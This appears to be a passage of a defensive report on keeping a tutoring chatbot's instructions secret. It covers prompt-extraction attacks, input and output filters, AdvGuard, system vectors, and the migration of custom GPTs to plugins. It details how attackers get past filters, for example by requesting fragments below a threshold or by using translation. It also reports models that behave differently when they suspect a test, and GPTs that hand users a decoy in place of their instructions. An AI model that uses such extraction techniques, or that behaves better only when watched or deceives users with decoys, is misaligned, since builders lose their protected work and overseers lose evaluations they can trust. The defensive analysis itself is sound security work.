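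As with defensive wording, training can lower the average success rate of attacks far more than the success rate of the best message an attacker can find. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, was an early example. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* showed that users could still get around the system prompt. GPT-5-Mini showed the same gap before the IH-Challenge training, doing far worse against adaptive human testers than in the tutoring test.

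The success rate of repeated attacks is worth measuring separately from that of single attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card of 5 February 2026 reports that single indirect attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time in one test without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some targets must have been far more resistant than others.

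Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. If a model guards secrets more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it guards them from a real student. OpenAI has not reported whether this affects the injection results.

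### Requests that the ranking does not settle

A ranking determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict, but the model first has to judge whether they do. The examiner's tutor must not write coursework. A student might ask it to correct the grammar in a finished essay or suggest a better opening sentence, and the examiner may never have thought about either case. Training pairs such as reversed words against capitals have one right answer that a program can check, but they don't teach a model which kinds of help a teacher would count as writing coursework.

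A model can also mistake something harmless for an attack. 鲍 reports that OpenAI observed the GPT-6 models sometimes mistaking obstacles in its tests for prompt injections. Exam papers are full of commands, such as "answer every part" or "show all working". If a student pastes one in, the tutor has to treat those commands as part of the question, without obeying them or refusing to read them.

Questions about the tutor itself are harder, because an honest student and a copier may ask the same ones. A student has good reason to ask why the tutor won't give the answer yet, whether it marks to the current syllabus, or why an answer lost a mark. A copier who asks whether the tutor limits hints, and then whether the limit is two, learns the rule from two truthful answers. The tutor could decline all such questions, as the Model Spec's rule against confirming or denying suggests, but then the honest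 student can't find out how the tutor judges their work. The examiner can avoid much of this by deciding what is actually secret. Anyone who uses the tutor will notice the two-hint rule, so the instructions could let the tutor explain it and keep only the marking guide secret.

A chatbot can stay honest by refusing to answer rather than giving a false answer. *A First Look at GPT Apps* describes 17 popular GPTs that all gave the same empty line as their instructions, presenting a decoy as the real text. This deceives users with legitimate questions as well as people trying to copy the GPT. Under Anthropic's rule against lying, a tutor built on Claude should not do this, even if the examiner asks.

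Secrecy can do more harm when the secret concerns the user's interests. Suppose the examiner tells the tutor to recommend the examiner's own paid course whenever a student does badly, and to keep this instruction secret. A student who asks whether the advice is independent needs a truthful answer to decide whether to buy the course. A model that follows the builder more faithfully is also more useful to a dishonest builder. The fake "Plus 5.6" GPT followed its script and sent people to malware whatever they typed. Training that ranks the builder above the user would help it do this, unless the platform's own rules, which rank above the builder's, stopped it.

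## Filters and transformed prompts

However well OpenAI trains its models, some message will probably still get the exam tutor to recite its instructions. A platform can add software that does not rely on the model following its instructions. This software can inspect a student's message before the model receives it, look for patterns across a series of messages, or compare the finished reply with the secret text. Another approach removes the readable instructions from the model's input, so that the model has nothing to copy.

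### Inspecting the incoming message

To protect skills, Wang and colleagues used a language model as a detector. It reads each message and outputs 1 if the sender seems to want the skill's internal text and 0 otherwise. A 1 stops the message before it reaches the agent. They tested the detector on their own 120 extraction requests and 120 harmless messages, and it classified all 240 correctly.

The test was easy, though. All the attacks were based on ten basic requests, and the detector's prompt warned about disguises such as "for a class", which resembles one of the invented settings in the attacks. GPT-5.4 wrote the harmless messages, which were all about finding skills. The exam tutor would receive messages that are harder to classify. For example, an honest student and someone trying to copy the tutor might both ask how it decides when to give a hint.

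*Proxy Barrier*, a 2025 paper, proposes a check that needs no list of disguises. A second model receives the message first, with instructions only to repeat it. If the message contains a command to drop earlier instructions, the second model may follow the command instead, and the software treats the failure to repeat the message as a sign of attack. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness. The check should work best on forceful messages, because a polite question that the second model repeats correctly will pass, even if the tutor then answers it too fully.

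### Tracking a user across messages

A student can also ask about the tutor's guidelines, then their order, then the exact wording of one. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system designed for such sequences. AdvGuard has access only to the user's messages and their order within a session, not to the replies or the secret instructions, so it can detect behaviour typical of extraction but cannot determine whether anything has leaked.

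1. A small model trained on extraction requests gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1. While a session has little history, AdvGuard blocks messages that score above 0.8.
2. The software compares the meaning of each remaining message with earlier ones. If the closest match is similar enough, it links the two. A set of 10,000 harmless messages determines how similar they must be.
3. For each group C of linked messages, it adds up the similarities w of the linked pairs: s<sub>C</sub> = Σ w<sub>ij</sub>. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually high.
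4. A neural network examines the pattern of links in any group that stands out. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in that session.

Suppose a student rewords a request for the marking guide 30 times, and each version has a similarity of 0.8 to the one before. The group's total is 30 × 0.8 = 24, while two related questions about oxidation might total 0.7. But a student who revises the same answer 30 times would also reach about 24, and the last step is meant to distinguish between such cases.

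Nayan and colleagues added attack messages from four extraction methods to five collections of harmless messages. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. In three collections of real and simulated conversations, it caught every attack message and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. Two existing filters that judge each message separately did much worse against LeakAgent, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. PromptGuard 2 caught about 35% of LeakAgent's messages, and LLM Guard caught about 72%.

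False alarm rates were 2.75% to 3.4% for mathematics word problems, the collection closest to what a tutoring chatbot receives, and below 1% for the other four single-message collections. Schoolwork probably produces many messages like these word problems.

The researchers also tested AdvGuard against two adaptive attacks on four open models. The attacks recovered the full prompt as an unbroken passage in 74% to 98% of cases without a defence, and in 1% to 9% with AdvGuard. These attacks adjusted to refusals but were not designed to evade AdvGuard. Earlier defences with similarly good results failed once attackers adapted to them specifically.

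Short attacks are a bigger gap because only the first step protects the tutor until a group reaches 30 messages, and many models in the Nevan test revealed their secret after one translation request. It is unclear how well the first step works alone. In one experiment it caught at least 95% of attacks with at most 1.2% false alarms, but in another it caught 69% and wrongly flagged 18.3% of messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The full system's false-alarm rate on WildChat was lower, at 3.18%, but Nayan and colleagues do not explain how later steps could undo blocks that the first step makes by itself.

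AdvGuard does not cover attackers who spread their requests across accounts or separate sessions. It also misses hostile text that arrives through a document or tool, such as instructions in a student's worksheet. It clears its record periodically, for example every 24 hours, so a slow attacker can start again. It was tested only on English messages. AdvGuard is designed to detect extraction, so it is not meant to stop a student who only wants the full solution to question 4.

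### Comparing the reply with the protected text

An output filter checks the model's reply before the student sees it. Suppose the tutor's instructions are again "Give two hints before any solution. Never write coursework." A simple filter finds the longest sequence of these nine words that the reply contains in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by nine. It blocks the reply if the result reaches a chosen threshold.

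| Reply | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My instructions are: Give two hints before any solution. Never write coursework. | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Students get a pair of clues first, then the answer. Do not do their assignments. | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Three separate replies: "Give two hints", "before any solution", "Never write coursework" | 0.33 each | All pass | All blocked |
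| I can give two hints before I show any solution. Where are you stuck? | 0.67 | Passes | Blocked |

The lower threshold catches the pieces but also blocks an honest explanation, and the paraphrase still passes. The attacker can then ask for two words at a time, which score 0.22. With a longer text, each piece can be larger. A filter that blocks replies containing 30% or more of a 2,000-word marking guide lets through 599 words per reply, so four replies are enough to extract the whole guide.

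Filters that look for short runs of copied words are better at catching pieces of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that used five-word sequences and concluded that such filters could not prevent extraction in general. A word filter could still be useful against YAML and TOML, the configuration formats that Sahu and colleagues found most effective, because these formats leave the words readable, while Morse code and Base64 hide them.

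Wang and colleagues tested an output filter that blocks a reply if GPT-5.4, judging by meaning, estimates that at least 60% of the skill has leaked, or if long passages of matching words cover at least 80% of it. They also tested three kinds of defensive wording that the platform adds when the agent loads the skill. The table averages their results over five models and 12 versions of the attack.

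| Defence | Complete copies, before | After | Estimated leak, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input detector | 57.5% | 0%, because it blocked every request | 0.86 | 0 |
| Short ban on disclosure | 57.5% | 35.8% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Ban before and after the skill | 57.5% | 36.5% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| SkillGuard-5, a detailed ban | 57.5% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Output filter | 54.2% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

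SkillGuard-5 names the protected material and instructs the model to reject claims of special authority, treat paraphrase and translation as disclosure, and give a fixed refusal. Its zero in the third column is misleading because a reply missing one word does not count as a complete copy. In one version of the attack on Kimi K2.5, the shared-wording score was still 98.75%. The researchers intended SkillGuard-5 to preserve ordinary help, but its printed wording requires a refusal whenever the model is unsure, and they report no false-alarm rate for it.

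The output filter's figures are partly true by definition, because it removes every reply with an estimated leak of 0.60 or more and the researchers measured the surviving replies with the same estimate. It blocked none of the harmless replies in their test. However, the word comparison ignores matching passages shorter than 100 words, so a request for 90 words at a time should get past that half of the filter. GPT-5.4 would also count each piece as a small part of the whole.

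When the researchers asked for the skill in different words, complete copies almost disappeared, but the estimated leak stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. Under its stated rule, the filter should have blocked all of those replies. But Wang and colleagues write that its thresholds are too permissive for heavily reworded text, so it is unclear how well the filter handles paraphrase.

Whether a tighter threshold is worth it depends on how many messages are attacks. Let a be that share, L the cost of a leak and B the cost of blocking an honest reply. Tightening pays if

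a × (extra share of attacks caught) × L > (1 − a) × (extra share of honest replies blocked) × B

Suppose one message in 500 is an attack, and a tighter threshold catches another 10% of attacks but blocks another 1% of replies to honest messages. The tighter threshold is worthwhile only if a leak is at least about 50 times as harmful as a blocked reply. The examiner might consider a leak of the marking guide that harmful, but not a leak of the two-hint rule, which any student can discover by using the tutor. Retries make the tighter threshold less attractive, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request, while an annoyed student may leave.

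Blocking a reply can also reveal information. Someone trying to copy the prompt who asks whether the limit is two hints, then whether it is three, may learn the answer from which reply the filter blocks. *PromptKeeper* (2024) avoids visible refusals by replacing a suspicious reply with one generated from a dummy prompt. It uses the probabilities of the words in a reply to test whether the secret prompt influenced that reply. The tests included 79 real prompts from the GPT Store and harmless-sounding questions such as "How can you help me?", which can also draw out instructions.

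In Nayan and colleagues' comparison, LeakAgent recovered the full prompt in at most 3% of cases against PromptKeeper, compared with up to 33% against a filter that removed leaked text from replies. But the dummy prompt that PromptKeeper uses when it detects a leak would not contain the examiner's rules, so after a false alarm an honest student might get a full solution in that reply.

### Taking readable instructions out of the input

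Some researchers replace the prompt with a substitute that has a similar effect on the model but means little to a reader. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) compared ordinary and substitute prompts under 105 extraction attempts. On average, an ordinary prompt that made the model talk like a pirate had an exact leak in 15.5 attempts and an approximate leak in 27.25. When a substitute replaced a prompt for a different style, an automatic check reported one leak, but only because the reply contained the word "poetic".

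ProxyPrompt (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. An optimisation program adjusts the substitute numbers using sample questions so that the model can still do the original task. The resulting numbers need not correspond to any words, so an attacker who gets the model to repeat its prompt should not recover the examiner's sentences.

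System vectors go further and remove the prompt from the input altogether. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, add a fixed vector v to the activations h of one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the effect. To find v, the researchers generate two replies to each sample question, one with the written prompt and one without it. They then use a version of direct preference optimization, the training method described earlier, to make the first reply more likely and the second less likely. This training changes only v, not the model's weights.

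They tested this with five custom GPT prompts from a public collection of leaked instructions, including a Stoic philosopher and a machine-learning teacher. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for each prompt, and they used 800 of these to fit the vector. GPT-4o also rated the extracted text against the original on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score of the most successful of ten attacks under each condition.

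| Model | No defence | Reminder to keep the prompt secret | System vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.14 | 6.38 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.43 | 7.85 | 3.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.44 | 7.50 | 3.73 |

The vector also made repeated attempts less useful. PLeak sends several requests and keeps the longest passage that the replies share. On Llama 3, this raised its score from 3.57 to 7.53 when the prompt was ordinary text. With the vector, the score stayed at about 2, because the wording changed from reply to reply.

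The quality loss was small. Replies followed the original prompt nearly as well as before, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. On questions written by a different model, the average quality score fell by between 0.08 and 0.37 points. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the five prompts mostly describe a role or a way of teaching. The results are therefore weak evidence that one vector could preserve a long list of exact rules.

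A score of about 3.5 also means that some of the content still leaked. A vector would not replace the marking guide either, because the tutor needs the relevant passage as text to mark an answer.

### Who can install these defences

Input detectors, AdvGuard and output filters all have to run between the student and the model, so only OpenAI could install them for a custom GPT. A builder who sells access through their own website and reaches the model through an API could add them themselves. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per message on average, which students would hardly notice. An output filter has to hold back at least part of the reply while it checks it.

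ProxyPrompt and system vectors need access to the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues didn't test ProxyPrompt because it requires the model's weights and a way to insert embeddings, and ordinary APIs accept prompts only as text. The strongest wording they tried, which listed known attack techniques, reduced extraction by 18.4%. They call this the practical limit for wording sent through such APIs. That claim seems too strong, since Sahu and colleagues got larger reductions by rewriting prompts, though they measured leaks differently.

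A platform would also have to fit a new vector whenever a builder edited the instructions or the platform changed the model. Cao and colleagues used two high-end graphics processors in most of their experiments. Because there are millions of custom GPTs, OpenAI might offer this protection only to builders who pay for it.

Researchers tested AdvGuard, system vectors and the skill defences in the laboratory, so the results do not show whether the GPT Store or Poe uses anything similar. Outsiders can sometimes infer that a filter exists from how a chatbot behaves, as Zhang and colleagues did when Bing Chat revealed its prompt in Japanese but not in English. But a student who receives a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

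If the examiner's instructions leak, a hidden marker might help show that a rival copied them. Sahu and colleagues mention that some system prompts may contain secret tokens for detecting prompt injection. Finding the same token in a rival's instructions would be strong evidence of copying, but a copier who notices it can delete it. An instruction that gives the chatbot an odd habit, such as always using the same invented compound in practice questions, would be harder to spot and could survive rewording. The examiner could also check for the habit by chatting with the suspected clone, without extracting its instructions.

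## Platform changes and designs that limit the damage of a leak

Filters and rewritten prompts are meant to stop a chatbot from revealing text it already has. A platform can also restrict who can access the chatbot and what its tools may do, and a builder can store valuable material outside the chatbot. For example, if a tutoring chatbot relies on an examiner's marking guide kept on a separate server, a student who extracts the chatbot's entire input gets only as much of the guide as the server has sent.

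### What OpenAI changed for custom GPTs

Most of OpenAI's changes dealt with the files and services around the model.

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public interface stopped returning sensitive file and action details | Outsiders reading those details with a direct query | In 2024, file names and sizes still reached the user's browser |
| Warning that users may be able to download files | Nothing by itself, though the builder can remove the file | Every route |
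| Only the builder can download an original file | Direct downloads | In 2024, users could still download copies |
| Separate storage for each chatbot | One chatbot reading another's files | A chatbot revealing its own files |
| Sharing permissions | People without access opening the chatbot | Extraction by anyone who has access |
| Domain limits on actions | Connections to unapproved servers | Extraction in the chat, and misuse of approved servers |

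None of these changes stops a student from asking the tutor for its instructions. Sharing permissions come closest, because they reduce the number of people who can try. In company and education workspaces, OpenAI lets a builder give colleagues one of three levels of access: to chat with the GPT, to view its settings or to edit it. Someone who can view the settings can read the configuration without prompt injection, so a school that hosts the exam tutor should give students only chat access.

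Domain limits mainly restrict builders, since a user's message can't add an action that the builder never defined. In a workspace that uses these limits, no action works until an owner approves at least one domain. Approving a domain also approves all its subdomains. If the examiner's database is hosted by a company that gives each customer a subdomain, approving the company's main domain would approve every other customer's server too. Approving only the examiner's own subdomain avoids this.

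ChatGPT may also ask the user to approve an action before it runs. This could protect a student whose worksheet contains hidden instructions, but a student who is attacking the tutor will approve the action.

Unlike public GPTs, workspaces give organisations access to their members' conversations with GPTs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. A school could therefore search these records for an extraction afterwards and find out who did it.

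### Should builders treat their instructions as public?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, lists prompt leakage among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. It argues that a leaked prompt does serious harm only when the developer has put something in it that belongs elsewhere.

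One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who overrides the prompt can exceed it. If the bank's own software enforces the limit, a customer who extracts the prompt learns only what the limit is. A password in the prompt is worse, because an attacker who extracts it can use it outside the chatbot.

OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of a chatbot's rules by watching its replies, even if they never obtain the exact wording. An attacker could work out the tutor's two-hint rule this way.

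Anthropic has published system prompts for its own Claude apps, which shows that a company can run a widely used chatbot without keeping the prompt secret. But the examiner mostly sells text that a reader of the prompt could copy, unlike the model that Anthropic sells access to.

Builders who sell only a cleverly written prompt can reasonably object that OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret leaves them with little to sell. The guidance focuses on preventing break-ins and unauthorised actions, and it barely covers products whose value lies in their wording.

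The reply is weaker as an objection to planning for a leak. The examiner can keep the instructions private and still assume they will leak. There is also a legal reason not to publish them, since trade-secret law requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret. It makes sense to keep the ban on disclosure but expect it to fail, and to decide what information to give the tutor with that in mind.

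### Moving the marking guide to a server

The redesigned tutor's instructions contain only what the examiner would be willing to make public, such as the two-hint rule, the tone of the replies and the ban on coursework. They contain no passwords, database names or details of who has special rights. The examiner keeps the marking guide on a server they control, and the tutor accesses it through an action.

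When a student submits an answer to question 4:

1. The student signs in to the examiner's service, and the platform attaches proof of that sign-in to the request.
2. The tutor sends the server the question number and the answer.
3. The server checks that this student has paid and has not reached the daily limit.
4. The server marks the answer, records the score and returns the result.
5. The tutor explains the result to the student.

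The server must identify the student from the sign-in, never from a name the model fills in. Otherwise a student could tell the tutor to submit an answer as somebody else, and the server would accept it. The same check replaces a rule such as "teachers may see full solutions". If a student tells the tutor they are a teacher, the server will look up the account and refuse the request. OWASP recommends enforcing access rights this way, with ordinary software that gives the same result every time and leaves a record. It also suggests separate agents for tasks that need different rights, so the examiner could build one tutor for teachers and another for students, with no tool for fetching solutions in the student version.

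The server records the score itself, so the tutor no longer needs a tool for writing scores into the database. A student could have misused that tool.

The examiner then has to choose what the server returns. The cheaper design sends the passage on question 4 to the tutor, which marks the answer. The student can then try to extract the passage from the tutor's input. In the stricter design, the examiner pays for a second model on the server, which reads the guide and marks the answer, and the tutor receives only a mark and a comment.

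Students can attack the second model too, because their answers are part of its input. Ordinary software on the server can limit the damage by accepting only a whole number from 0 to 6 and one of 20 standard comments, such as "missing unit", and discarding anything else. The server then has 7 × 20 = 140 possible replies, each of which carries at most

log<sub>2</sub> 140 ≈ 7.1 bits

of information. Suppose the guide has 3,000 words and each carries about 8 bits, or 24,000 bits in all. Even a student who completely controlled the marking model would need roughly 3,400 submissions to get the whole text out. That student could still make the model award full marks, so a teacher should not treat the scores as exam results.

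### What a copier can still learn

A copier can still extract the tutor's instructions, the description of its marking tool and the standard comments. They can also submit answers to learn what earns marks. Suppose each of 40 questions has six marking points. The copier submits a complete answer, then six versions that each leave out a different statement, and sees which omissions lower the mark. That takes seven submissions per question, or 280 in all.

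With a limit of 30 submissions a day, the least time that one account would need is:

| Design and method | Submissions | Least time | What the copier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server returns the passage, and the tutor reveals it | 40 | 2 days | The guide's wording |
| Server returns a mark and comment, and the copier removes statements | 280 | 10 days | Which statements earn marks |
| Server returns a mark and comment, and the copier controls the marking model | About 3,400 | Nearly 4 months | The guide's wording |

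These figures are illustrative and assume that every submission works as planned. The limit is also much less effective if accounts are cheap. If accounts cost $5 each, an attacker could buy ten for $50 and finish either of the first two attacks in a day. An honest student, however, may want more than 30 answers marked the evening before an exam.

The server gives the examiner a record of submissions, which a custom GPT does not. An account that submits the same answer seven times, with one sentence missing each time, is easy to spot, although a careful student who keeps revising an answer could look similar. The examiner might slow such an account down and ask questions before closing it.

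The redesign does little against overrides. The server can withhold the examiner's solution until it has recorded two requests for hints, but it can't stop the platform's model from solving the question with its general knowledge of chemistry. A student who gets past the two-hint rule will still get an answer, though not the examiner's.

### The retirement of custom GPTs

The examiner would now have to build this design as something other than a custom GPT. On 18 August 2026, a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted the company's help page as saying that personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI announced on 11 September that it planned to retire existing GPTs as well, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported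 that plugins, which replace GPTs, work in both ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex.

The main dates for Enterprise workspaces are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | Affected workspaces lose the ability to create GPTs |
| 11 December 2026 | Standard retirement |
| 28 February 2027 | Retirement for workspaces with an approved deferral and for FedRAMP workspaces |

FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services, and workspaces under it can still create GPTs.

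OpenAI's pages give different final dates for approved deferrals. The September release notes gave 11 February 2027, as did the help page on GPTs in early November. By late November, OpenAI had changed the help page to 28 February, but its page on managing GPT access still had the earlier date. The later date appears to be current, but an administrator with a deferral should go by the notice in their own workspace. Other dates have moved too. Pickaxe, which sells a competing tool, reproduced an earlier schedule in which users could no longer create new GPTs after 25 September.

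According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, these dates are for the Enterprise transition and may differ for other plans. A public GPT follows the schedule of the workspace where its builder created it, even if the person using it has a personal account. An examiner who built the tutor on a personal account should follow the notice in that account. Students who can use a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it. A thread on OpenAI's forum where builders discussed access concerns in the migration had 112 replies by 18 November, according to the forum's index.

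Migration also creates a security problem. Once a builder has migrated a GPT, the original stays usable until it is retired but becomes read-only. An examiner who then notices a password in the old instructions can't delete it, and students can keep trying to extract it. The examiner should remove the password before migrating and cancel it at the service it opens, since someone may already have a copy.

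OpenAI's migration turns the instructions into a skill inside the plugin and keeps connected apps, but builders have to rebuild custom actions separately, according to Pickaxe. Knowledge files can move with the instructions. An examiner who accepts the automatic migration could therefore end up with the marking guide inside the plugin and no connection to the score database, which is nearly the opposite of the safer design. It would be better to remove the guide before migrating. In mid-November, a forum user complained that OpenAI's Plugin Creator had no way to delete a skill or file, so a mistake may be hard to undo.

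### Can people who install a plugin read its skills?

According to OpenAI's *Skills*, the model at first sees only a skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a request matches the description or when the user calls the skill by name. An attacker therefore has less to extract from an unrelated conversation than from a custom GPT, but one chemistry question is enough to load the tutor's instructions. The attacker can then try to extract them as Wang and colleagues did.

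Some people can read a skill's files without having to extract them, though. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces that have the admin page for skills can open any skill's details there and download the skill. A school that installs the examiner's skill in its workspace may therefore be able to copy it with a menu command.

OpenAI's documentation does not specify whether everyone else can read a plugin's full instructions. *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users to review a plugin's description, skills and apps before they install it, but they might see only a summary of the instructions. Sharing a plugin does not give the recipient permission to edit it, but they may still be able to read its instructions in full.

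Codex gives more reason to expect that users can read the skill files. OpenAI says that uninstalling a plugin removes a bundle from Codex, and that users can turn a plugin off by editing a settings file on their own computer. This suggests that Codex also stores the skill files on the computer, where users could open them in any text editor. A builder can also make the files public accidentally. Workspace administrators can import plugins from GitHub, and if the builder's repository is public, anyone can read the files there without installing the plugin.

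A builder should therefore assume that people who install a plugin can read its skills. This assumption does little harm if it is wrong, while an examiner who assumes the opposite could expose the whole marking guide. Defensive wording in a skill is also less useful if users can read the file, because a rule against revealing the text has no effect on someone who opens it.

Poe has an explicit setting that lets builders hide a bot's prompt from the public, though users can still try to extract it in the chat. The examiner would be somewhat better off with this setting than with a skill file on every student's computer, but neither would be a good place for the marking guide.

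### What a connected server can keep private

A plugin can connect to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a model calls tools on another computer. OpenAI recommends adding an MCP server when a workflow needs live data, sign-in, controlled actions or code that runs on the builder's own infrastructure, and the marking service needs all four.

The program code, passwords and whole marking guide can stay on the server. The model must receive anything the server returns, as well as the names and descriptions of the server's tools, which it needs to choose which tool to call. Prompt injection against the chatbot can't expose text that never leaves the server, though someone could still break into the server by other means.

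This protection depends on where the server runs. Plugins can also include local MCP apps, which run on the user's computer. A student who installs a local version of the marking service may have the guide on their disk, so the examiner should use a remote version.

An examiner with no server could use ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's hosting service, which can run an MCP app for a plugin on any ChatGPT plan. The Site's settings have a place to store keys as secrets, and OpenAI tells builders to keep keys out of chats, source code and the Site's content. Each student also needs access to the Site. Using Sites is easier than renting and maintaining a server, but someone still has to write and test the marking program, perhaps with ChatGPT's help. That is more work than making a custom GPT, which could be finished in an afternoon by typing into a form.

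OpenAI's rules for published plugins support parts of this design. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires tools to return only data directly relevant to the user's request, and builders must label any tool that changes something outside the conversation. These rules exist to protect users, but the first also suits the examiner, who wants to send only a mark and a comment.

Other rules make it harder to catch a copier. The server must not collect or reconstruct the full conversation, so the examiner sees submitted answers but not the messages in which a student tried to extract the instructions. Builders also must not track patterns in users' queries unless they disclose the tracking, keep it narrow and give users meaningful control. The examiner would need to explain the daily limit and any search for repeated near-identical answers in the plugin's privacy policy. It is unclear how much control students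 could have over a check meant to catch them.

To get the plugin into the public directory, the examiner must verify their identity and give OpenAI's reviewers a working demo account with sample data. The account should give access to an invented marking guide rather than the real one. OpenAI also bans copycat designs and the use of other people's intellectual property without permission, so the examiner has grounds to complain about a clone once they have found it and can show that it is one.

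### What a builder may sell through a plugin

OpenAI lets builders sell only physical goods through plugins. Builders may not use a plugin to sell digital products or services, including subscriptions, credits and digital content, or offer a free version to lead users towards such a purchase. The examiner could sell a printed revision book through the tutor plugin but could not sell access to the tutor.

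As an exception, customers who have already paid may sign in to an existing account and use whatever their subscription includes. The examiner can therefore sell subscriptions on their own website and have the server check each student's account when the plugin calls it. If a student hasn't paid for a feature, the plugin may explain this and link to a page that describes the available plans, but not to a checkout or a page that starts an upgrade. The examiner also may not charge extra for access through ChatGPT or make the plugin worse than the same service on the website.

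This arrangement partly answers the complaint that builders have nothing left to sell. A copier who reads the skill file learns how the tutor talks to students and which tool it calls, but the server will not mark answers for the copier's customers. To compete, the copier has to run their own marking service and rebuild the guide by submitting answers, then rebuild it whenever the examiner revises it. This works only for builders who have something worth putting on a server. If a chatbot is just a name and a well-written prompt, moving the prompt to a server gives little protection, because the platform's model still needs the text to behave as the builder wants.

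The builder also has to find customers elsewhere. A student who discovers the tutor in OpenAI's directory has to leave ChatGPT, find the examiner's website, pay there and come back to sign in, and some will give up. FormWise, a competitor that gains if builders leave OpenAI, made a related complaint about workspace agents, another of OpenAI's replacements for custom GPTs. It wrote that "the resale story is gone", because every client must buy their own ChatGPT seat to use what the builder made. That objection does not apply directly to plugins, which are available across ChatGPT plans. But running a website, a payment system and a server is a different job from writing instructions for a chatbot, and many of the people who built custom GPTs will not want to do it.
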